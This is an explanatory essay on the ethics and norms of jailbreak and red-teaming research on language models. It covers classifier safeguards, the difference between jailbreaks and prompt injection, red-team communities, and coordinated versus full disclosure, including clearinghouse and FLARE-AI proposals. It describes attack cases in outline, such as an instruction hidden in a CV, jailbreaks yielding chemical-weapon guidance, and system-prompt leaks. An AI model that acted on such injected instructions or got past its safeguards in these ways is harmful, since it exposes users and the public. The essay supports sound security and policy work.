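# The ethics and norms of red-teaming and jailbreak research on language models

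## Jailbreaks, red-teaming and the hacker vocabulary

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do the "agents" that browse the web or write software on a user's behalf. Developers, the companies and groups that train and release these models, add safeguards because they do not want the models to help with every request. Other people, some as a job and some in their spare time, try to get past those safeguards, often to find the weak spots before someone dangerous does. They have taken much of their vocabulary from computer security, a field that has argued for decades about what someone who finds a flaw owes to the product's maker, its users and everyone else.

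### How safeguards work

The oldest safeguard is part of the model itself. After a first round of training on a huge body of text, a model will continue almost any passage. The developer then trains it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of the model's own attempts, with refusal treated as the good answer to a dangerous request. This makes refusal likely, but not guaranteed, when a request resembles the dangerous ones in the training data. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a short paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes the line between answering and refusing as an approximation from training data, which better data can sharpen but never perfect.

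Because models don't always refuse dangerous requests, some developers add classifiers, separate AI systems that scan a model's inputs and outputs and block whatever looks dangerous. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trained its classifiers on examples generated from a written list of rules, which allow college chemistry homework but prohibit making banned chemical agents. In Anthropic's tests, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but it added 23.7% to the computing needed and made the model refuse slightly more harmless questions. A version from January 2026 adds only about 1% to the computing needed and refuses about one harmless question in 2,000.

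Classifiers miss some dangerous requests and flag some harmless ones. For Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, Anthropic deliberately set them to flag some requests that it knew were probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. Flagged requests about cybersecurity or biology go to a weaker model instead. The trade outlet SecurityWeek reported that at least 95% of early sessions never triggered this switch, but the rest evidently included many ordinary questions about health. Two months after the release, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut the number of switches for biology by about 85%.

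Access controls, which limit who may use a given capability, and monitoring of past use for abuse add further layers of protection. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) calls this defense in depth, because if one safeguard fails, another may hold. The same update reported tests in which sophisticated attackers still got through about half the time when they had ten tries. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their own testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

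Most of these layers work only while the developer runs the model, as with a closed model, which people can use only through the developer's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers set during training) and alter them. They can then run the model without the developer's classifiers or monitoring, and can retrain it to refuse less. In late 2025, Bengio estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

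### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its safeguards should block. Suppose a developer trains a model never to give away the ending of a detective novel. If a user asks outright who the murderer was, the model refuses. If rephrasing the question makes the model name the murderer, the new wording is a jailbreak. The word comes from phones, whose owners "jailbroke" them to get around the manufacturer's restrictions.

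A narrow jailbreak works for one request or a few, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across many different harmful requests. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because a person planning something serious usually needs many answers. Definitions of "many" vary. In CNAS's definition, the requests may span unrelated subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Anthropic's newer classifiers, requires only that the technique consistently get past the safeguards on a majority of the target questions in one domain, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

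Anthropic's headline claim depends on how a universal jailbreak is defined. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system in that paper, and none of them got answers to all eight test questions in the detail that an unprotected model would give. Anthropic summarized this as no universal jailbreak yet discovered. But the testers did find one "high-risk vulnerability", the paper's label for an attack that answers more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Because that is a majority of the questions, the claim arguably fails on the paper's own definition, although it holds on the stricter test of all eight.

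People also disagree about which safeguard a prompt must defeat to count as a jailbreak. Shortly after Fable 5 came out, a well-known hobbyist who goes by Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and announced that the model was "liberated". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that Pliny had got past the model's conversational refusals, a familiar weakness of nearly all language models, but not the separate classifiers that guard against the most serious misuse. Anthropic added that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest held only general information already in public sources. On this account, a true jailbreak has to give meaningful help toward something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. The following month Anthropic used the word more loosely, for unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards,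 and acknowledged that some jailbreaks unlock only minor misbehavior. This looser usage is the common one, and Pliny's result probably was a jailbreak in that sense, though not an important one.

Unlike a jailbreak, in which the user gets a model to break its developer's rules, a prompt injection lets an outsider turn the model against its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant hides an instruction in a CV for the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter has broken no rule but is harmed if the trick works. It can work because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one run of text, with no inherent difference between the two. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this.

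People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined "prompt injection" in 2022, was still complaining about the confusion two years later in a blog post insisting that the two are different (Willison, 2024). By Willison's test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from someone else.

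### Who attacks models, and what they call it

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, with no intent to do harm. The term comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy and a blue team defends. Red-teamers of language models use both jailbreaks and prompt injections, and a criminal could use the same ones.

Developers' own staff do much of this work before a release, and developers also hire outside firms. SC Media reported on two firms that tested a weaker Claude model fitted with Fable 5's safeguards. 10a Labs tried for 20 hours to get help with ransomware and failed. After five days of work, Trajectory Labs used the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Anthropic also ran a private bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It drew 2,000 submissions and no jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards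 and Innovation, both government bodies, partner with developers to test models before release. Academics also attack models, mostly without any arrangement with the developers.

Since 2024, Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has run an online Arena where people compete for money by tricking models into breaking their rules. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, puts the community at about 15,000 people and says the most successful of them on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the contest that opened in October 2026, which offered $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for more sensitive work, sometimes on models without safeguards, where vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements. Its chief executive told Kahn that the pool of capable volunteers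 has shrunk because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot.

Hobbyists were jailbreaking language models before most of this existed. For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. They began with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one for more names. The group included research scientists, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems), an artist, a game designer and a person who did inventory at a weed farm. Their employers included Microsoft and Google. The researchers used grounded theory, which builds an account from what people say rather than testing a hypothesis. They recorded about 27 hours of video, attached 265 labels to more than 2,000 passages, sorted the labels into groups,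 and judged the sample large enough once new interviews added little.

The participants had no common name for what they did. Six called it prompt engineering, four red-teaming, four prompt injection and only two jailbreaking, while individual answers included "scrying" and "spellcasting". The researchers chose red-teaming because of five traits they saw in the interviews: people seek out limits, are not malicious, work by hand, work as a loose team, and have an "alchemist mindset", which means mixing things together without knowing why they work. The paper also uses terms loosely. It describes HackAPrompt as a source of jailbreaks, though entrants in that competition mostly had to make a model print the harmless sentence "I have been PWNED". By Willison's test, many of the entries look more like prompt injections, since entrants had to overcome a prompt template that the contest imposed.

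The finding about malice rests on what people said about themselves, and the researchers had sought out people who shared their jailbreaks openly. They concede that nobody was likely to confess to a crime. The interviews show that a community with harmless aims existed, but not how typical it was of everyone who jailbreaks models. The phrase "by hand" partly reflected a choice about what to study, since automated attacks already existed. It is also now dated, as Cunningham and colleagues mention experts who found universal jailbreaks for one of their intermediate systems with the help of automated tools.

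Most interview participants attacked models out of curiosity or for fun, on their own time. A few did it for a living, and many enjoyed the attention online. Many were also worried, and one wanted the public and the head of OpenAI to see that safeguards fail immediately against a clever opponent. Participants learned from one another by posting what worked, and Inie and colleagues' working definition of red-teaming includes sharing outputs with peers "for the benefit of model development and public knowledge". Only one participant recalled any criticism for publicizing jailbreaks. Professional security testers, by contrast, normally report to a client.

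### Hats and disclosure

Computer security classifies hackers as white, gray or black hats, based on whether they have permission to attack a system and what they intend. A white hat has permission and intends to improve security, a gray hat has the same intention but lacks permission, and a black hat is a criminal. The image comes from Western films, in which the hero wears a white hat and the villain a black one, and it had entered computing slang by 1990.

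A 2013 case illustrates gray-hat hacking. Khalil Shreateh, an unemployed security researcher, reported a flaw to Facebook's bug bounty program, which dismissed the report. He then used the flaw to post on Mark Zuckerberg's page. Facebook fixed the flaw but refused to pay him because demonstrating it on a real account had broken the program's terms. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues put much academic work on attacking language models in a similar category, since the researchers seldom have a mandate from anyone. Whether the hat labels fit jailbreakers at all is open to dispute.

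Any hacker who finds a flaw must also decide whom to tell. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the product's maker first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. The finder hopes the flaw will be fixed before attackers read about it. In full disclosure, the finder publishes immediately. This warns users and other defenders as early as possible, but it informs attackers at the same time.

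People have drawn four main views from this tradition about what someone who finds a language model jailbreak owes, and to whom. Some hold that finders should tell the developer first, some that they should publish jailbreaks openly, and some that they should keep the dangerous ones confidential. Others deny that most jailbreaks are security vulnerabilities. Which view is right depends on whether the hacker labels fit, who is harmed, how severe and fixable a jailbreak is, and how far disclosure norms still apply once models are cheap to copy.

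## The case for telling the developer first

A jailbreak resembles an ordinary software flaw in that an outsider often finds it before the developer does, and anyone who learns the method can use it until the developer responds. People who take the resemblance seriously think the finder should warn the developer privately and allow some time to act. In return, they think the developer should reply, try to fix the problem, and leave the finder free to talk about it afterward.

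Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, draw on experience to argue for telling the developer first. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks as an independent researcher, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers. They say a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it learns of one. Some developers dispute that claim. Much of the case depends on it, because a private warning does little good if the developer can't fix the problem.

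### The steps of coordinated disclosure

Suppose a researcher finds that a photo-sharing app shows private albums to anyone who changes one digit in a web address. The researcher reports this privately to the company, whose staff check that the flaw is real and decide how urgent it is compared with other reports. Both sides keep quiet while the company writes and tests a fix, a period called the embargo. The researcher may try out the fix before its release. The company then publishes an advisory, which describes the flaw, tells users what to do and, by custom, credits the researcher. Finally, users install the new version.

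Two international standards describe this process. ISO/IEC 29147 covers a company's dealings with outsiders, from receiving a report to publishing an advisory, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers what the company does internally. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts the internal standard into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness and deployment.

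The Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since its founding in 1988, according to its *CVD Guide* (CVD stands for coordinated vulnerability disclosure). It acts as a go-between when a finder can't reach a company, when a flaw affects many companies, or when the finder and the company disagree. Its *Reasons to Engage a Coordinator* lists common disputes, including whether anyone can reproduce the flaw, whether it matters for security, and how much to publish and when. People who report jailbreaks run into all of these disputes.

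Fixing a closed model mostly doesn't require users to install anything, because every user has the fix once the developer changes the service. Owners of phones and office computers, by contrast, may take weeks to update. An embargo on a jailbreak could therefore be shorter than one on an operating system flaw, provided the developer can find a fix as quickly.

### How researchers and companies reached a compromise

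The older name for this practice was responsible disclosure. According to Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), most software companies took that to mean that a finder told no one but the company until it released a fix. A company that never fixed the flaw could therefore expect the finder to stay silent indefinitely. Supporters of full disclosure hoped to make companies release fixes faster. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* also describes a movement called anti.security.is, which wanted to stop the publication of exploits (working methods of attack) altogether, because people with little skill would use them to break into systems.

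The argument resumed in June 2010, when a Google engineer disclosed a flaw in Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. Prince (2010) observed in *Responsible Disclosure Remains in Murky Waters* that companies tend to respond faster under the threat of public scrutiny. In July, Microsoft replaced the word "responsible", which many researchers found loaded, with "coordinated". The drafters of the ISO standard had already cut the word from their title.

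Microsoft changed slightly more than the policy's name. Katie Moussouris, who wrote the company's explanation, accepted that details might come out before a fix if attackers were already using the flaw. If a company didn't respond at all, Moussouris suggested that the finder first publish a limited warning, with advice for users but no working attack. Still, *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) conceded that the policy was not a huge departure from the old one, and it set no deadline. Microsoft defended this by saying that, in its experience over ten years, attacks became significantly more likely once details were public. The company gave no figures and had an obvious interest in the conclusion, but the claim is plausible and compatible with Prince's observation, since publication can both help attackers and push companies to act faster.

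Other organizations supplied the deadline. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to release a fix and publishes the flaw if none arrives. If the maker releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can update. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced that the team would also tell the public that it has reported a flaw, within about a week of doing so. The notice names the company, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists flaws that the team reported to Apple on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027.

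A deadline gives the company time and assures the researcher that the company can't bury the finding by ignoring it. There is some evidence that this works. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up companies' patches.

The compromise is less strict than its supporters in AI sometimes suggest. CERT/CC, the best-known coordinator in the software world, knows of no requirement that finders report a flaw to the maker, and it accepts that going public can be a valid choice. Anyone who says a jailbreaker is obliged to tell the developer first is therefore asking for more than CERT/CC does.

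### What happens when the flaw is a jailbreak

Finding somewhere to send the report is already hard. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products and found that 96 of them (36%) had no public channel for reporting security flaws of any kind. That figure overstates and oversimplifies the problem for jailbreaks. Only 8% of the companies that provide models lacked a channel, compared with most sellers of data-science platforms.

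The larger obstacle is that the channels often don't accept jailbreak reports. Of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaking, only three accepted reports of it, whereas all nine that mentioned improper access to data accepted reports of that. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may not be feasible. OpenAI excluded some AI flaws that it couldn't fix directly, and Meta excluded some that people couldn't reproduce consistently.

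A year after Piao and colleagues finished collecting policies, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bounties for jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted into the program and sign a nondisclosure agreement before submitting anything.

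Anthropic handles cybersecurity differently. It has opened an unpaid program for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks, and anyone can submit without a secrecy agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. This is close to coordinated disclosure in software. Anthropic set up the program after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5, days after its launch, over an alleged jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, determines which channels a developer opens. Their evidence is one company's behavior, but severity is a poor explanation for the contrast, since few people would consider help with biological weapons less dangerous than help with cyberattacks.

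Google sends people who find jailbreaks to the reporting tools inside its products, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form explaining why the content is illegal in their country. Users who give a thumbs-down get no acknowledgment, and those who use the form are told that action isn't guaranteed. Both tools deal with a single answer, so someone with a technique that works on hundreds of requests has nowhere to describe it.

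SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excludes model issues from its bounty program and directs people to an email address for safety reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak. The message contained screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

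This is one report to one company, described by the person who sent it, and we don't know from this account whether anyone at SpaceXAI read the message or quietly changed the model. But the reporter had followed the company's own instructions, and the finding was about as serious as a jailbreak can be. Better connections help only somewhat. FAR.AI tests models for many developers and has personal contacts at others, but in Gleave's experience, they listen, dispute the severity, and set their own timetable for any fix.

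Silence is common in software too. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* includes companies that can't be reached, decline to act or stop responding. But a software researcher can publish at the deadline, and because the company knows this, the researcher seldom has to surprise anyone. Someone with a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons can't responsibly threaten to publish it, because publication would put the public at risk. Moussouris's milder suggestion, a warning with advice for users, doesn't carry over well either, because users have nothing to install or switch off. The researcher still has the obligations of coordinated disclosure but lacks the leverage that made software companies meet theirs.

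### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a remedy in two stages, the first of which each developer could begin immediately. Developers would accept jailbreak reports all year, across many kinds of harm, instead of running contests that last a month or two and target one product. They would also loosen their secrecy agreements so that researchers could warn governments and other affected developers, and could describe their work in general terms after a fix.

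The developer would also publish the scale it uses to grade severity, in enough detail for a biologist or a security expert to apply it. Currently, developers grade the reports themselves, often on scales the researcher can't see, and a company that advertises how well its safeguards hold up has a reason to grade low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would ideally let a researcher appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and the overruling would appear in published statistics.

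The remaining measure is for developers to routinely share jailbreak data and fixes with one another, much as makers of self-driving cars share crash data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already brokered such an agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use it heavily and publish how much they use it.

In the second stage, a third party would take over much of the work. This clearinghouse would have four functions:

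- It would take in reports from users and researchers throughout the year, after checking who they are.
- It would grade every report on a single scale, which the leading developers would help to write, and outside specialists would check the answers that looked dangerous.
- It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help the developers share fixes.
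- After the embargo, it would help finders publish under their own names, pay them from a fund that the developers supply, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

The clearinghouse's grading and figures would probably make the most difference. A developer can dismiss a stranger's email as exaggerated, but it would find it harder to dismiss a grade on a scale it had helped write. The funding is more awkward, because the clearinghouse would take money from the companies it grades. It would also hold working jailbreaks, some of them not yet fixed, which would make it an attractive target for thieves and spies.

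### The flaw report and FLARE-AI

Other researchers had been working on the same problem, starting with reporting procedures. In 2024 Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed adapting the software industry's disclosure process to AI. Organizers tested the idea that year at DEF CON, a hacker convention, where participants supported their reports with statistics and an independent panel settled disputes. In March 2025 Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, announced a fuller plan from 34 authors in machine learning, law, security and policy.

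MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* quotes Longpre describing the existing situation as "a little bit of the Wild West". Some people posted their jailbreaks on X, while others told one company about a jailbreak that might affect many. Some told nobody because they feared that a developer would ban or sue them. The plan therefore also asks developers for a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.

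The plan's basic tool is a standard form. The reporter identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, says which of the developer's policies it breaks, includes time stamps, and adds tags that help the developer set priorities. For flaws in what a model writes, the reporter should also say how often the bad answer appears, because a model may refuse a prompt nine times and comply on the tenth. A measured rate gives the developer something to test even when no single attempt is certain to work, which partly answers Meta's objection about reproducibility.

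The form covers flaws, a deliberately broader category than security vulnerabilities. Flaws include biased or untrustworthy answers, as well as jailbreaks, whether or not anyone considers them a computer security problem. The completed form would go to a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass it on to everyone who has a part in fixing the flaw, from suppliers of training data to the developers of the affected systems. Longpre and Appel want reporters to be able to submit to developers anonymously, whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to know reporters' identities. Identity checks may scare off the frightened researchers Longpre described, but anonymity makes it harder to keep out people who are trying to get information about other reports.

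Part of this now exists in FLARE-AI (short for "flaw reporting for AI"), a free website with public source code that went online on July 1, 2026. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations and had security researchers try early versions on real flaws they had found. Researchers wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail.

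FLARE-AI's designers tried to satisfy both by asking only what the case requires. The reporter first answers yes or no to whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual material depicting children. If the last answer is yes, the site directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because holding or sending such material may be a crime. Otherwise the reporter fills in between six and about 30 fields, and the site turns the answers into a file that other organizations' software can read. The site keeps no central store of reports, so reporters can download the file and send it themselves, or choose recipients from a list.

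CERT/CC is one of the recipients. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that a report can go into the same system that CERT/CC uses for software flaws. CERT/CC staff review the report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build on their models. They can also publish a notice and give the flaw a number in CVE, the standard public catalog of vulnerabilities. But a jailbreak report would have to wait behind many others. At a forum in July 2026, participants told the CVE Program (2026) that AI tools were finding so many software flaws that the workload was growing at every stage, from checking reports to fixing the flaws.

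It's less clear which developers take part. Longpre and colleagues consulted staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Cohere, NVIDIA and Hugging Face, and several of the organizations involved have committed to connecting to the system. But a developer can advise on the form without agreeing to act on the reports it receives. At the launch, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described the site as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organizations. The developers consulted did not include SpaceXAI or any Chinese company. Since the system is voluntary, it may work best with the companies that were already the easiest to reach.

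### Jailbreaks that work on several developers' models

A jailbreak that works on one developer's model often works on another's. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that combined simple, publicly available techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models tested. If a finder reports a jailbreak that works across models to only one developer, the others stay exposed. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to their competitors.

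The finder could write to all of them, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling in forms. A bounty's secrecy agreement also may not clearly allow such reports. Even a patient finder with no such agreement would struggle with the timing, which is the main reason to involve a coordinator.

CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* distinguishes two ways a software flaw can affect many companies. Often the companies have all built the same faulty component into their products, so the component's maker writes one fix and the others install it. Apps built on another company's language model are in much the same position, since their makers can wait for the model's developer to act. In what CERT/CC calls a horizontal supply chain, each company has made the same mistake in its own product and has to write its own fix. A jailbreak that works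 on Claude, GPT and Gemini is a flaw of this second kind, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each train their own models and build their own safeguards.

Disclosing a software flaw is hard when it affects many companies. In 2002 researchers found flaws in the way many companies' products handled SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. CERT/CC still counts this among the most complex disclosures it has coordinated. In another case, more than 23,000 Android apps failed to secure their connections properly, and CERT/CC dealt with thousands of companies. Disclosing jailbreaks should be manageable by comparison, since only a handful of companies develop the most capable closed models.

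With even three developers, though, it is hard to time the announcement. If one fixes a jailbreak in a week and announces it, attackers have a good idea of what to try on the other two. If it waits for the slowest developer, the jailbreak has to stay secret for longer. The chance of a leak grows with the number of parties and the length of the embargo, so CERT/CC advises considering shorter embargoes for cases involving more parties. Someone else may also find the same flaw during the embargo, as happened with Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. CERT/CC considers documented cases of this relatively rare, but it may be more common with jailbreaks if combining public techniques turns up so many of them.

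A coordinator can set one disclosure date for everybody and has no product of its own to protect. But according to CERT/CC, coordinators sometimes withhold a warning from a company they can't trust to cooperate. With jailbreaks this would be a difficult choice, because the developer least likely to cooperate may also have the weakest safeguards, and withholding the warning would leave its model exposed.

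### Developers that would rather not know

All of this assumes that developers want the reports, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some may not. They quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting the risks of their models, since "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". In a negligence case, the plaintiff generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen. A company that had been emailed screenshots of its model explaining how to build a chemical weapon would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. If nobody at the company opened the email or wrote an assessment of it, a court would have less written evidence to consider.

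The evidence that developers think this way about jailbreak reports is thin. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm from their most advanced models. OpenAI backed away from the bill after a public backlash, and Anthropic had lobbied against it from the start. The testimony shows that at least one large developer worries about liability, but not that anyone has ignored a jailbreak because of that worry. CERT/CC, which has long experience with companies that stop responding, says the usual reason is that their attention has moved elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay people to report some of the most dangerous jailbreaks, which creates the kind of record that a company afraid of lawsuits would avoid.

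Ignoring a report is also risky for the company. The sender keeps a copy, and an automated reply is evidence that the message arrived. A jury might think worse of a developer that received a detailed warning and did nothing than of one that tried to fix the problem and failed. So a policy of not knowing protects a company mainly when senders give up early or have nobody else to tell. A clearinghouse would weaken that protection by keeping a dated record outside the company, but a developer that fears such records would then have a reason not to join. Lawmakers could remove that fear by barring the use of these reports in court, but this would also take evidence away from people harmed with the help of a jailbroken model.

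Governments could instead require developers to accept and answer reports. Longpre and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and other rules have begun to require incident reports, but those duties mostly concern harm that has already happened, while early jailbreak reports are meant to prevent harm. Without a legal duty, the best substitute for the missing deadline may be the step Project Zero added in 2025. A clearinghouse could announce within a week that it had sent a particular developer a report of a serious jailbreak, and later say whether the developer had responded, without publishing the method. Attackers would learn only that a jailbreak existed, which they probably assumed already, and the developer could no longer ignore the report unnoticed.

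## The case for publishing jailbreaks openly

Supporters of full disclosure would publish the method behind a serious jailbreak, along with the news that it exists, so that anyone can check it. A notice without the method puts some pressure on the developer, but the public has to take the finder's word for it, and the developer can answer that the problem is minor. Supporters also think that capable attackers find most flaws on their own, and that companies fix a flaw faster when their customers can see it.

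### Locks, ciphers and software

The argument for publishing security weaknesses is older than computers. In London in 1851, the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs picked two locks reputed to be unpickable. Some people worried that discussing the weaknesses of locks would teach burglars. An 1853 treatise that drew on Hobbs's work replied that burglars already knew much more than any book could teach them, and that honest owners were the ones who suffered from not knowing.

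In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs applied similar reasoning to military ciphers. He argued that an army should assume the enemy will capture its manuals, so a cipher has to stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can quickly replace a stolen key, but not a whole system. Engineers use the term "security through obscurity" for relying on attackers not to know how a system works, and they mostly regard it as a mistake. A safeguard that fails once someone finds the right wording looks like an example. But Kerckhoffs's rule is about designing systems that don't depend on attackers' ignorance. It doesn't imply that someone who finds a flaw should tell attackers about it.

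The case for publishing security flaws openly came out of frustration with software companies and with CERT/CC, which in its early years passed reports to companies privately and published little until a fix existed. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people posted flaws in detail, often with instructions for exploiting them.

The security writer Bruce Schneier gave the best-known defense of full disclosure in a 2007 essay, calling it "a damned good idea". He argued that secrecy protects users only if attackers can't find the flaw themselves and the company will spend money fixing a flaw nobody knows about. He thought both assumptions were false. A flaw usually harms customers more than it harms the company, so the company treats it as a public-relations problem, which publicity makes worse. Companies ignored flaws that researchers reported privately, and dismissed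 flaws as theoretical when researchers announced them without the details. If Schneier is right, a norm against ever publishing the details would also undermine coordinated disclosure, because companies could go back to ignoring private reports.

### What the public can learn about safeguards

Developers now rely on safeguards to release models they would otherwise consider dangerous, so it matters a great deal whether the safeguards work. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) describes Fable 5 as the supposedly safe version of a more dangerous model and notes that people bypassed its restriction on cyberattacks within days. Anthropic disputes some claims about those bypasses, and customers who read only its announcements have little way of knowing who is right.

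Customers can't infer much about a model's safeguards from how advanced it is. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that every leading model could be jailbroken but that the effort required varied enormously. Experts took about five hours to get help with biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Within six months, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. Scores on capability tests accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and Davies credited the improvements to engineering effort. A developer that neglected this work could therefore sell a very capable model with weak safeguards, and its customers might not notice.

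Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* questions the safeguards on GPT-5.5. OpenAI lets everyone use the model but relies on these safeguards to keep its most dangerous hacking abilities for vetted users. The UK institute found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that outside testers had confirmed its final safeguards blocked every verified serious jailbreak for cyberattacks. Despite these assurances, the article says "we have no idea if that safety stack is good enough".

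This is a good argument for publishing test results, but a weaker one for publishing methods. The public learned that GPT-5.5 had been jailbroken in six hours, but not how. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, which came out in July 2026, likewise disclosed that the institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. Readers can act on that information, for instance by not relying on the safeguards to stop an untrustworthy employee from misusing the model.

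People believe the UK institute, however, because it is a government body with privileged access. An unknown researcher who announces "I broke this model in six hours" lacks that credibility, and the method may be the only convincing proof. ClawdBytes' *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* (2026) describes a researcher named Malinor, who published a technical paper about an alleged flaw in Claude and says 94 days had passed without a reply from Anthropic. Malinor pointed out that other researchers could use the same product to evaluate the claims. This is one side's account, and Anthropic may have read the report and decided that nothing was wrong, but publication at least lets others judge.

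It's harder to show that publication improves safeguards. Phone jailbreakers have long claimed that it does. The hacker Pwn20wnd, who found the flaw behind a 2020 iPhone jailbreak, told VICE that iPhones become more secure every year because Apple learns from public jailbreaks and from attacks it discovers in use. Pwn20wnd had an interest in saying so, and the remark doesn't show how much Apple learns from each source.

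0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, tested its catalog of known attacks on three successive Claude models. *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* (2026) reports 130 working jailbreaks on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, where testing ended early. We would expect such a drop if developers learn from known attacks, but the counts don't show how much they learned from public posts rather than from private reports or their own testers. Resistance to old attacks also may not carry over to new ones.

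### Pliny the Liberator

Pliny the Liberator, who remains anonymous, is the best-known advocate of openness by example. Pliny has announced jailbreaks of new models on X, often soon after their release, and keeps a public GitHub collection of jailbreak prompts for models from many developers. Pliny also publishes what are said to be system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything.

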